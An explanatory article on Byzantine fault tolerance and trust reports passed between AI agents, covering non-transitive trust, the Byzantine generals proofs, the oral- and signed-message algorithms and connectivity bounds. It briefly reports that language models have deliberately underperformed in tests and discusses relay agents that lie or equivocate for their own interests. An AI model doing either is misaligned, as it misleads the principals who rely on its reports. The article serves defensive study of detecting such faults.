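# Byzantine faults and trust reports: why an intermediary's word about others cannot be taken as true

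## What it means to rely on an intermediary's word

Byzantine fault tolerance is the study in computer science of what a system can still guarantee when some of its parts behave arbitrarily, whether they break, stop responding or send false information. The problem matters whenever one party must decide whether to rely on another that it knows only through an intermediary's reports. For example, a buyer may have only the contractor's account of a subcontractor, and a flight computer may have only the sensor readings that another unit passes on.

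Suppose an AI agent, A, asks another agent, B, for a market analysis. B does part of the work and hands the rest, cleaning a large data set, to a third agent, C. B later reports to A that sub-task 2 is complete, with a quality score of 0.87, and that it used 5 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one specialised processor). A has never exchanged a message with C, and B's report is its only information about C's work.

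*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, gives this status line as an example of how such chains might work and explains why A cannot simply check on C itself. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but C has no obligation to answer to A. B may also prefer to hide its supplier from its client, and the two links may use different monitoring protocols with different levels of detail. The paper proposes that B sign its report on C and that an outside body certify B's monitoring procedures, so that A monitors B's ability to monitor C. Certification helps, but A must then trust the certifier too, and an earlier review of B's procedures does not show whether B's current report is true.

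From here on, A is the party that must decide, B is the intermediary, and C is the party B reports on. Each is a *node*, any participant that sends and receives messages, whether a computer, an organisation or an AI agent. B's status line is a *trust report*, one node's statement about how far another can be relied on, or what the other did or said. A *relay* is a node that passes on another's message or reports its content.

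### Three claims in one report

When A reads B's line, A observes only that B says C is reliable. A does not observe whether B believes this or whether C is reliable. Any one of these three claims can be false while the other two are true, so A cannot conclude from B's line alone that C did good work.

Suppose C invented a tenth of the records and B's spot check happened to miss them. B sincerely reports that C is reliable, but C is not. Or suppose C did excellent work, but B never looked at it, suspects that C is careless, and entered 0.87 because clients rarely query a number like that. The report is then true by luck. A comes to no harm this time but learns nothing about C, since B would have sent the same report whatever C had done. B might also know that C is good but tell A that C is poor, to keep the supplier for itself. A then loses a useful partner.

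*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) distinguishes trust in an intermediary's honesty from trust in its competence. Let X be any statement, such as "C's work is sound". A trusts B to be *honest* about X if A, believing that B says X, concludes that B believes X. A trusts B to be *competent* about X if A, believing that B believes X, concludes X. A needs both inferences to conclude from B's word that C's work is sound. A long record of honesty does not make B a good judge of C's data cleaning. For machines, Christianson takes believing X to mean having authority to act as if X were true, so the definitions also apply to software.

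The X in these definitions matters because trust is always about something. Christianson borrows several everyday examples from the security writer Bruce Schneier, including a friend whom one would trust to repay ten dollars but not ten thousand.

### Why trust does not pass along the chain

If A trusts B and B trusts C, it does not follow that A should trust C. Christianson's first counterexample involves no dishonesty. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol because she has given him excellent service. Carol takes such care with his car because she is attracted to him and would like to go out with him. Bob's trust in Carol is justified and his report is sincere, but Alice still gets a worse deal than he did.

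Bob's evidence was only about how Carol treats him, and a hundred more good services would not have changed that. C may likewise do careful work for B, a large repeat customer, and rush a job it knows is for a stranger.

Christianson accepts that Alice may choose to trust Carol on Bob's recommendation. He objects to the stronger view that her trust follows automatically, as a rule of inference, which he calls promiscuous transitivity. Under that rule, if Bob decides to trust Rob, then Alice trusts Rob too, even if she believes that Rob wants to empty her bank account. If Bob keeps his arrangements private, she may not find out until it is too late. Trust in this sense always carries risk, since anyone who is certain has no need of it, so the rule lets Bob expose Alice to risks she never accepted. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, had already objected that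 one party can in effect add to another's trust assumptions without the other's consent, and sometimes without their awareness.

Christianson also looks for a flaw in the logic, because an unwelcome consequence does not prove a rule invalid. Suppose Alice hears Carol say X. Alice reasons that Bob would believe X if he knew what Carol had said, because he trusts Carol. Since Alice trusts Bob's competence, she concludes that she should believe X too. This argument is suspicious because it does not depend on Bob's honesty, and would work just as well if he were a liar.

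In his counterexample, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's secret key. Her machine is about to shut down for good while Bob is offline, and she must either broadcast the key so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it so that nobody else can. Bob's security policy determines which she must do, but Alice has not seen it. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Alice takes the number to be the key, but Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Bob has said nothing to Alice, so he has not betrayed her trust, and Carol has kept faith with Bob. Alice's mistake was to assume that what Carol said to her is also what Carol said to Bob.

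The repair is to include the listener in the definition, so that A's inference starts from "B says X to A". A may then assume that B would tell A whatever B tells others, but does so knowingly. The key example depends on a private understanding between Bob and Carol, which is rather unusual. The garage example seems more troubling in practice, since it requires only a supplier who treats some customers better than others.

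Unlike trust, reliance passes along the chain. If Alice relies on Bob for some operation and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, even if Alice has never heard of her. Christianson argues that this need not involve trust, because Alice may be able to check the outcome. In his example, Bob has the authority to issue a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, and Alice does not. Bob leaves the testing to Carol, but the tests are public, so Alice can find out whether Bob acted correctly by repeating them or asking someone she does trust to repeat them.

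A can likewise avoid depending on B's honesty to the extent that it can test C's output directly. How much it can test depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formal code verification, where checking can be automatic, with open-ended research, where A needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Even a good check covers only what it tests. Rerunning the security tests would show Alice whether the software passes, but not whether Carol kept a copy of it.

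### How a report comes to be false

When A cannot check a report, it matters what could make the report false. One possible cause is a malfunction, which can produce false reports without any intent to deceive. On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for the space shuttle mission STS-124, one of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second one did too, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the remaining two also began to disagree, so no two of the four agreed, although all four were healthy. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the disagreement to a cracked diode in a unit that relayed data to the computers. The crack weakened some of the electrical pulses, and because the four receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, they stopped detecting those pulses at different moments. As a result, the computers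 received different messages from the same relay.

B may also be under someone else's control. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that gave the field its name, considers a perfectly good processor whose human operator is trying to disrupt the system. A node compromised in this way may still hold valid credentials and so pass an identity check.

An intermediary that no attacker has compromised may still mislead out of self-interest. In what economists call the principal–agent problem, someone who acts for another has their own goals and may withhold information to serve them. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although language models have deliberately underperformed in controlled tests. They expect this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations, or for other agents,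 whose objectives nobody else knows.

In the remaining cases B is sincere. C may have deceived B, and B passes the falsehood on. Or B may apply a different standard from A's. The score of 0.87 might mean that 87 per cent of the records passed a format check. If A takes it to mean that 87 per cent of them are correct, A is wrong about C even though nobody lied.

### Assuming the worst

The Byzantine approach is to defend against faulty behaviour whatever its cause, instead of building a separate defence against each of these causes. An early version appears in the design of SIFT, a computer that SRI International, a research institute in California, developed for NASA to control aircraft too unstable to fly safely without one. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) observed in *SIFT* that no amount of testing can measure a failure rate as low as such an aircraft needs. They therefore had to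 prove reliability mathematically, and they excluded only behaviour that they could show to be sufficiently improbable. They had to account for all other behaviour, even if it "may seem unrealistically malicious".

Their example was a set of three clocks that stay synchronised by repeatedly setting themselves to the middle of the three readings each one sees. This works if a faulty clock shows both neighbours the same wrong reading, but it can fail if the clock shows them different readings. Suppose the good clocks read 100 and 102, and the faulty one appears as 99 to the slower and 103 to the faster. The slower clock sees 99, 100 and 102, and the faster sees 100, 102 and 103. Each good clock's own reading is already the middle one, so neither adjusts, and they continue to drift apart. A clock can show different readings without anyone intending it, because two detectors can register a badly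 degraded pulse at slightly different times.

Lamport and colleagues described faulty components as traitors among a group of generals, who "may do anything they wish". A *Byzantine fault* is accordingly a fault with no limit on behaviour, so the node may lie, stay silent or collude with other faulty nodes. Canini's university lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* lists software bugs, hardware failures and hacking as possible causes, but the definition does not depend on the cause. A guarantee that holds under any behaviour therefore holds whether B is broken, hijacked or greedy.

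The Byzantine fault model fits less well when B is sincere. A relay that faithfully repeats what C told it has followed the rules, and a protocol would ordinarily count it as a correct node. Lamport and colleagues state that if an input device supplies meaningless values, their method can at most ensure that all the processors use the same one. A designer who wants protection from an honest but mistaken B therefore has to count B as faulty, and the protocol's guarantees hold only while the number of faulty nodes stays below a limit. If C fools every relay in the same way, or all the relays share the same poor standard, the number of faulty nodes exceeds that limit at once.

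The assumption that a node may lie is meant for the worst case and doesn't imply that most nodes do. Designing for that case adds a lot of overhead. Lamport and colleagues say that the only way to reduce it is to assume something about the kind of failure, for example that a computer may stop answering but will never answer incorrectly. They think designers cannot make such assumptions where a system needs extremely high reliability. For a routine purchase, A may reasonably treat B's report as evidence and weight it by B's record. That gives A a probability, which may be all it needs, but not a guarantee.

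### Equivocation, signatures, and two kinds of guarantee

The faulty clock and the cracked diode both produced what computer scientists call *equivocation*, the behaviour that makes Byzantine faults so hard to handle. In *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues describe it as making conflicting statements to different processes. B equivocates if it tells A that C's work was sound and tells another client that the same work was worthless. Each message looks fine by itself, so the two clients can detect the conflict only by comparing what B told them.

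Comparing notes helps little if B can deny having sent one of the messages. A *digital signature* prevents this. B computes it from the message with a secret key that only B holds, and anyone can verify it with a matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards agency NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use it as evidence to convince a third party. Anyone who sees two contradictory reports on the same matter signed by B can therefore tell that B equivocated, unless someone has stolen B's key. Of the three claims, however, a signature establishes only that B said C is reliable, not that B believes it or that C is reliable.

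No signature is strictly unforgeable. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a signature is only a piece of data, so a faulty machine might produce it by chance, though designers can make that chance as small as they wish. Protection against a deliberate forger depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for computers to solve in practice. That protection has become less certain. On 2 December 2026 three US government bodies acknowledged that recent discoveries by AI companies have implications for cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. A day later NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring standards that a quantum computer could break, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

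A *cryptographic hash* is a fixed-length string that a public function computes from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. If B sends A the hash of its log of C's work, B cannot later change the log undetected, because the altered log would no longer match the hash. But the hash does not show that the log was accurate in the first place, since a false log also matches its own hash.

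Guarantees come in two kinds. A *safety* property means that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness* property means that something good eventually happens. Manolios and Trefler's *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* credits the distinction to Lamport. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property of a program's execution combines a safety property with a liveness property. For A, safety might mean never paying for bad work on B's word, and liveness might mean eventually paying for good work. If A rejects every report, it is safe but gets nothing done. B can attack liveness without lying, by not answering. A cannot at first tell whether B is silent or slow, so it has to decide how long to wait.

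## The Byzantine generals: agreement when a relay may lie

Comparing what B told A with what B's other clients say they were told exposes equivocation only if those clients tell the truth. If one of them contradicts what B told A, A cannot tell whether B equivocated or the other client lied. The Byzantine generals problem is to determine how many participants and rounds of messages are needed to guarantee that the honest participants agree on the same version.

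Engineers at SRI met the problem while designing SIFT, and *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gave the first solutions. Lamport later wrote that, before the paper, people had generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty one. Knowledge of the problem spread slowly. In 1997, an engineer who had worked at Boeing told him that Boeing's passenger-plane designers had known of it since 1986, but that its military designers still did not understand it in the early 1990s.

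The story about the generals appeared two years after the first paper. Lamport thought the well-known dining philosophers puzzle got more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, so he and his colleagues gave this problem one too.

### The two conditions

Several divisions of an army surround an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. Each general tells the others what he has observed, and each combines the reports by the same rule, such as a majority vote. If all the loyal generals have the same reports, they reach the same plan. The problem is therefore to get one general's report to all the others, because a method that works for one sender can be repeated for each.

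Lamport and colleagues call the sender the commander and everyone else a lieutenant. They require two things:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

IC stands for *interactive consistency*, the name Pease and colleagues used in 1980. In their version, every processor has a private value, such as a clock reading, and compiles a list of all the processors' values. The honest processors must all end up with the same list, and its entries for honest processors must be correct. Its entries for faulty processors can be anything.

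Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. IC1 holds if every lieutenant always retreats, and IC2 holds if every lieutenant obeys the order the commander sends him.

For trust reports, B is the commander and its report on C is the order. B's clients, including A, are the lieutenants.

Lamport and colleagues start with *oral messages*, whose content the sender fully controls. They assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient can detect when an expected message is missing. A traitor therefore cannot tamper with messages between two other generals. A traitor also cannot stall everyone by keeping silent, because the lieutenants treat silence as an order to retreat. But a traitor can lie about what someone else said. The basic algorithms also assume that any two generals can exchange messages directly, and the requirements are stricter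 when some cannot.

### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a loyal commander orders his two lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1, "he said 'retreat'". Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he must attack, as he had to then. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. One loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates IC1.

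Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of this argument, even though its conclusion is correct, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of messages, and it isn't obvious that a cleverer protocol with many more exchanges would also fail.

Their caution was reasonable. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, discovered that another team's published algorithm for this kind of problem was flawed, even though it came with a proof, only when they tried to verify it formally. They concluded that informal proofs seem unreliable in this area and recommended machine-checked proofs wherever safety is at stake.

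### A proof that covers every protocol

Pease and colleagues had already proved that three processors cannot reach agreement if one is faulty, even with unlimited rounds of messages. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt found a shorter proof in 1986. Roughgarden (2021) sets it out for one sender and two receivers in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*.

Suppose a protocol works for three generals, one of them a traitor. The protocol is a program that runs on each general's machine. It takes as input the machine's role, the identities of the other two generals and, on the commander's machine, the order.

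Install the program on six machines, making two copies of each role, one red and one blue. Give the red commander the order "attack" and the blue commander the order "retreat". Then connect the machines in a ring, in this order:

red commander – red Lieutenant 1 – blue Lieutenant 2 – blue commander – blue Lieutenant 1 – red Lieutenant 2 – back to the red commander

Each machine's two neighbours play the two roles that it does not, so its local position is the same as in an ordinary group of three. Nobody designed the program for a ring, so the six machines together may not do anything sensible. But they can still run, and each pair of neighbours below behaves just as it would in some real group of three.

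- **Red commander and red Lieutenant 1.** Imagine a group of three in which these two are loyal and Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. The traitor simulates the other four machines of the ring on his own computer and passes messages between them and the loyal pair. The loyal pair receive exactly what they would receive in the ring. By IC2, red Lieutenant 1 attacks.
- **Blue commander and blue Lieutenant 2.** Here Lieutenant 1 is the traitor and simulates the other four. By IC2, blue Lieutenant 2 retreats.
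- **Red Lieutenant 1 and blue Lieutenant 2.** Here the commander is the traitor and simulates the other four, including both commanders. By IC1, the two lieutenants do the same thing.

In the ring, red Lieutenant 1 must attack, blue Lieutenant 2 must retreat, and both must do the same thing. That is impossible, so the protocol cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how the program works, so it also rules out protocols that nobody has thought of yet.

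### Attempts to get around the limit

The proof assumes that the program makes no random choices. Coin flips do not help much, even if the generals accept an occasional failure, as the research blog Decentralized Thoughts shows in *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 Error is Impossible for n≤3f* (2021). Suppose each condition may fail with a probability below one third. Then red Lieutenant 1 attacks with a probability above two thirds, and blue Lieutenant 2 retreats with a probability above two thirds. Both happen together more than a third of the time, so the two lieutenants disagree more often than the protocol allows. For three nodes of which one is faulty, Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, calculated that the best achievable probability of agreement in a restricted model is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62 per cent.

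The same Decentralized Thoughts post also covers a weaker goal, *crusader agreement*, in which an honest node may answer that it cannot tell, but two honest nodes must not give opposite answers. Three nodes cannot achieve even this when one of them is faulty.

Settling for rough agreement does not help either. This matters for trust reports because they often contain a score. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander who sends a time of attack. Loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he gave. If three generals could do this despite one traitor, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time is 1:50 or later would retreat. A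 lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other what he had decided and copy him, or retreat if the other was undecided too.

If the commander is loyal, both times fall close to the one he sent and neither lieutenant needs to ask the other. If he is a traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot choose to attack while the other chooses to retreat. Exact agreement among three generals would then be possible, but the ring of six machines shows that it is impossible. A protocol that promises only that A and B's other clients will hold similar scores for C therefore needs as many participants as one that promises identical scores.

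The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a protocol that survived two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six, so the protocol would still work, but three generals cannot reach agreement when one may be a traitor. The same argument rules out any group of 3f or fewer in which f may be traitors, since each of the three generals has to play at most f parts. With oral messages, a group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors, which means four generals for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

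### The oral-message algorithm

Lamport and colleagues show that 3f + 1 generals are also enough. Their algorithm, OM(f), is recursive. In OM(0), which assumes no traitors, the commander sends his order to every lieutenant and each obeys it. For larger f:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other lieutenants, acting as the commander in a run of OM(f − 1) among them.
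3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the order he received himself and the orders that the others passed on to him. If there is no majority, he retreats.

With four generals and at most one traitor, in the second step each lieutenant sends one message to each of the others. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders everyone to attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who tells the other two that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 does the same, and both conditions hold.

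Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. All three are loyal and pass on what they heard, so each ends up with two copies of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all three attack.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same three messages in both cases, so he still doesn't know whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 lied. Not knowing this made agreement impossible with three generals, because the two explanations called for different actions, but with four generals both explanations call for an attack.

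When the values are scores, the lieutenants can use the median instead of the majority. If B gives its three clients different scores for the same work (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9), and the clients truthfully pass these on to each other, each client has all three scores and settles on the median, 0.5.

With two traitors among seven generals, the lieutenants can no longer safely exchange plain messages in the second step. A traitorous lieutenant can give different colleagues different accounts of what the commander told him, so the algorithm calls itself to treat each lieutenant's account as a separate Byzantine generals problem. If the commander is a traitor, only one of the six lieutenants is, and OM(1) can handle one traitor among six. All loyal lieutenants then hold the same list of six orders and reach the same result.

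If the commander is loyal, both traitors are among the six lieutenants, which is more than OM(1) is designed to handle. Lamport and colleagues cover this case with a lemma showing that OM(m) still satisfies IC2 with k traitors as long as there are more than 2k + m generals. The condition holds here because six is more than 2 × 2 + 1. Each loyal lieutenant therefore recovers the four loyal lieutenants' accounts correctly, and four out of six is a majority.

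The number of messages rises steeply. Lamport and colleagues put it at up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), or 6 for four generals. That counts only the final round, and the commander's three original messages bring the total to 9. Adding up all the rounds gives 156 messages for seven generals and 3,609 for ten. The generals can combine many of these into longer messages, but the amount of information remains large. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, later found an oral-message algorithm in which the number of messages grows at most as the fifth power of n, but it takes 4f + 4 rounds instead of f + 1.

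Gascon and Tiwari (2014) showed in *A Synthesized Algorithm for Interactive Consistency* that the 1980 algorithm can fail if faults come and go, even when no node is malicious. To be safe, f has to include every node that misbehaves at any point during the run, not just the largest number that misbehave at once.

### The signed-message algorithm

The proof with six machines also shows how signatures can help. In its third case, a traitorous commander has to simulate two lieutenants as well as the two commanders. If the protocol requires every general to sign every message, he can't do this because he doesn't have the lieutenants' secret keys. Roughgarden explains that the proof fails at this step. *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n≤3f* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) attributes the limit more generally to the adversary's ability to simulate honest participants. Bitcoin removes that ability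 in another way, by requiring participants to solve puzzles that take a lot of computation.

For signed messages, Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals' signatures are secure. They assume nothing about traitors' signatures, so traitors may share their keys. Under the algorithm SM(f), each lieutenant keeps a set of the different orders he has seen with the commander's signature.

1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
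2. A lieutenant who receives an order that is not yet in his set adds it. If fewer than f other lieutenants have signed the message, he adds his own signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not yet signed.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies a fixed rule to his set. If it contains one order, he obeys it. If it is empty, he retreats. If it contains several, any rule will do as long as everyone uses the same one, for example to retreat.

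Suppose there are three generals, the case that was impossible with oral messages, and the commander is the traitor. He sends Lieutenant 1 a signed order to attack and Lieutenant 2 a signed order to retreat. Each forwards his order to the other. Both lieutenants now have the set {attack, retreat}, apply the same rule and retreat. They also know the commander is a traitor, because only he could have signed both orders.

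If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor instead, he cannot forge a "retreat" order with the commander's signature, so Lieutenant 1's set contains only "attack", and Lieutenant 1 attacks. Lieutenant 2 can no longer make the commander look like the traitor, and Lieutenant 1 can now distinguish the two situations that previously looked identical to him.

The lieutenants must look for contradictions, not just count votes. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #2*, gives an example with six generals in which voting fails although every signature is genuine. The lieutenants echo the commander's signed order once and then follow the majority, but the commander and one lieutenant are traitors. The commander signs "attack" for two of the loyal lieutenants, "retreat" for the other two, and both orders for his accomplice. The accomplice echoes "attack" to the first pair and "retreat" to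 the second. Each member of the first pair counts three votes for attacking (from the commander, his partner and the accomplice) and two for retreating, while each member of the second pair counts the reverse. Under SM, every loyal lieutenant would have noticed that the commander had signed two different orders.

### Why timing matters

Signatures alone do not guarantee agreement, because a traitor can send a signed order too late for the recipient to relay it. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) illustrates this with a two-round protocol in which lieutenants accept any order the commander has signed. A traitorous commander sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed attack order only to Lieutenant 1 in the second and last round. Lieutenant 1 accepts the order but has no time to pass it on, so he attacks while the others retreat.

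The remedy is to accept a message in round k only if it carries k signatures from different generals. A message accepted in the last round, round f + 1, must have f + 1 signatures. At most f generals are traitors, so at least one loyal general has signed it, and he sent it to everyone else when he did. If a message arrives earlier, the recipient still has time to forward it. Either way, an order that reaches one loyal lieutenant reaches them all, so they all end up with the same set of orders.

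Decentralized Thoughts remarks that the 1982 paper does not state this rule where it presents the algorithm. The paper later gives a matching time limit. A processor waits for a message with k signatures until k(μ + τ) after the start, where μ is the longest possible message delay and τ is the largest difference between the clocks of two honest processors.

Signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement only when there is a known limit on message delays. Without such a limit, an honest node cannot distinguish a late message from one that was never sent, and f must again stay below a third of n, even with signatures (table in Decentralized Thoughts, 2021). Every node also needs the correct public key of every other node before the protocol starts, and the protocol does not supply these keys.

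How strong the signatures must be depends on whether B might merely malfunction or be hijacked. For malfunctions, a very simple code is enough. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A broken machine that doesn't hold the secret has about a 1 in P chance of producing the right result. Lamport later complained, in his note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, that most people had missed this point. They rejected signatures as too demanding and built systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough. If someone has hijacked B, only real cryptography is enough. In either case the reports need serial numbers, or a relay could present B's signed praise of C from last year as B's current opinion.

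SM works with any number of traitors, but only for those who take part in it. Roughgarden considers an outsider who asks the participants afterwards what they decided. If half of them are dishonest and agree on a false answer, the outsider gets two conflicting answers with equal support. The participants cannot prove which is true by showing their messages, because the protocol depends on when each message arrived, which they cannot prove later. If A is not a participant and only polls B's clients once they have finished, A needs more than half of them to be honest.

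### How many rounds it takes

Both algorithms need f + 1 rounds of messages. Dolev and Strong proved that when at least two nodes are honest, no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds, whatever the messages contain, even signatures. The result holds even if faulty nodes never lie and only fail to pass messages on.

SM would fail with one round fewer. If the commander and f − 1 lieutenants are traitors, they can produce a message with f signatures and show it to a single loyal lieutenant in round f. He has to accept it, and if that is the last round, he cannot tell anyone.

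To cover all protocols, Dolev and Strong start from a run in which everyone behaves correctly and the commander orders an attack. They then alter the run one message at a time, so that at least one honest node receives the same messages as before. That node makes the same decision, and by IC1 so do all honest nodes. If the protocol has only f rounds, f faulty nodes are enough to continue like this until the commander sends nothing, and the honest nodes still have to attack. But the same steps, starting from a run in which the commander orders a retreat, lead to the same silent run, so the honest nodes would also have to retreat.

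The number of messages was much easier to reduce. In Dolev and Strong's 1982 algorithm, a lieutenant forwards at most two different orders, because two contradictory orders are enough to prove the commander is a traitor. The total therefore grows only with the square of n. Ten honest generals would send at most 180 messages, compared with 3,609 in OM(3). In a 1983 journal paper, Dolev and Strong reduced the total further, to an amount proportional to n times f, still in f + 1 rounds.

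The minimum of f + 1 rounds applies to the worst case. Protocols that make random choices can finish much sooner on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes protocols that use signed messages among n = 2f + 1 nodes and take ten rounds on average, however large f is, if the adversary must choose in advance which nodes to corrupt.

### Agreeing on a report does not make it true

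Suppose B and four of its clients, including A, run SM to distribute B's score for C. IC1 means that A and the other honest clients all use the same score. IC2 means that if B is honest, they use the score B sent. Both conditions can hold even if the score is wrong about C.

Suppose B knows that C invented a tenth of the records but still sends all four clients a signed score of 0.87. The clients forward it, find no contradiction and agree on 0.87. B has lied, but an honest node could have sent every one of the same messages. As Roughgarden notes, a dishonest sender can pretend to have a different private input, and nobody can detect this. The protocol therefore establishes what B told everyone, but not whether B reported honestly or whether C is reliable.

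If A and B's other clients share a blacklist or pay C jointly, they have to act on the same report, so they need IC1. A client who buys alone has less use for it. That client benefits mainly because B now takes a risk by praising C to one customer and disparaging it to another. If the messages are signed, the contradiction is proof against B, but with oral messages the clients agree on a score and may never learn whether B or one of them lied. B's clients must also know of one another, which B may prefer to prevent.

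The same limit applies to a faulty input device, so Lamport and colleagues recommend taking an important input from several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. They add that extra radars alone are not enough, because the processors must still agree on what each radar reported.

A can do the same with trust reports by asking several parties about C. Suppose five reporters each send a score to all the clients through the protocol, and every client takes the median. If three reporters have checked C's work properly and give it 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90, while two liars give it 0.10, the median is 0.85, so the liars have hardly moved the result and all honest clients have the same number. But if three of the five have only repeated the 0.95 that C claims for itself, the median is 0.95, whatever the other two found.

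## Sending a report through a network with lying relays

The algorithms so far assume that any two nodes can exchange messages directly, but A has never exchanged a message with C. Any message from C to A has to go through B.

Suppose B has promised A a sound data set. C, which is honest and can reach A only through B, wants to warn A that the data set is flawed. B can change the warning to "sound" or drop it. Lamport and colleagues observe that if traitors relay every message from a commander to a lieutenant, nothing can guarantee that the lieutenant gets the order. The chain from C through B to A is the smallest example. A can question C repeatedly, but B can answer every question in C's name. If C signs its warning, B cannot change it undetected, but can still drop it.

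A needs other routes to be sure of hearing from C. The number it needs depends on how many relays may be faulty and whether C can sign its messages.

### Dolev's two conditions

Two routes are *disjoint* if they share no relay. The *connectivity* of a network is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split it. *Multi-hop Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Honest Dealer Made Practical* (2019) illustrates both ideas with a cube that has a node at each corner and a link along each edge. Three disjoint routes join opposite corners, and an attacker must remove three nodes to separate them. These numbers match because of Menger's theorem, by which the largest number of disjoint routes between two nodes without a direct link equals the smallest number of relays that block every route. So if A has at most 2f disjoint routes to C, some group of at most 2f relays blocks every route from A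 to C.

Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that without signatures, the honest nodes can reach agreement if and only if fewer than a third of all nodes are faulty and the number of faulty nodes is less than half the network's connectivity. Tolerating f faults therefore requires at least 3f + 1 nodes and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. Lamport and colleagues had already adapted OM to networks with missing links, but with the minimum of 3f + 1 generals, their version still required a direct link between every pair.

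A network can have enough nodes but too few disjoint routes between them. A ring of 100 nodes is large enough to tolerate 33 faulty nodes, but only two disjoint routes join any two nodes that are not neighbours, so the ring cannot tolerate even one. If the aim is only to get an honest C's message to A, only the number of disjoint routes matters.

### Why 2f routes are too few

Take f = 1 and suppose that C can reach A only through two relays, B1 and B2. A knows that at most one of them is faulty. Consider two situations:

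- **B2 is faulty, and C's message is "flawed".** B1 passes the message on. B2 ignores the real C, simulates a C whose message is "sound", and behaves towards everyone else as an honest relay for that simulated C would.
- **B1 is faulty, and C's message is "sound".** B2 passes the message on. B1 ignores the real C and simulates a C whose message is "flawed".

Either way, A receives "flawed" through B1 and "sound" through B2. Follow-up questions don't help, because the real and simulated C run the same program and each receives messages from only one relay. Their answers are therefore the same in both situations. A would have to conclude "flawed" in one situation and "sound" in the other from identical messages, which is impossible. For larger f, the same argument works if a group of f relays replaces each of B1 and B2.

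Dolev's *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) uses a similar four-node network to show that agreement fails. He describes the faulty relay as a "filter" that makes the nodes on either side see different values. Even knowing that the faulty node is one of the two relays would not help them.

The argument requires that the blocking relays can be split into two groups, either of which might be entirely faulty. Hesterberg, Lincoln and Lynch (2015) proved in *Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that such a split makes delivery impossible, and that if no blocking group can be split this way, honest nodes can always get messages to each other.

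Their condition lets a designer use knowledge of where faults can occur. Suppose seven nodes are split into a group of three and a group of four, and each node is linked to every node in the other group but to none in its own. The connectivity is three, so Dolev's bound allows one fault. But if each group contains at most one faulty node, the network can tolerate two. Nodes in different groups communicate directly. Nodes in the same group send each message through every node in the other group, and the receiver accepts the majority version.

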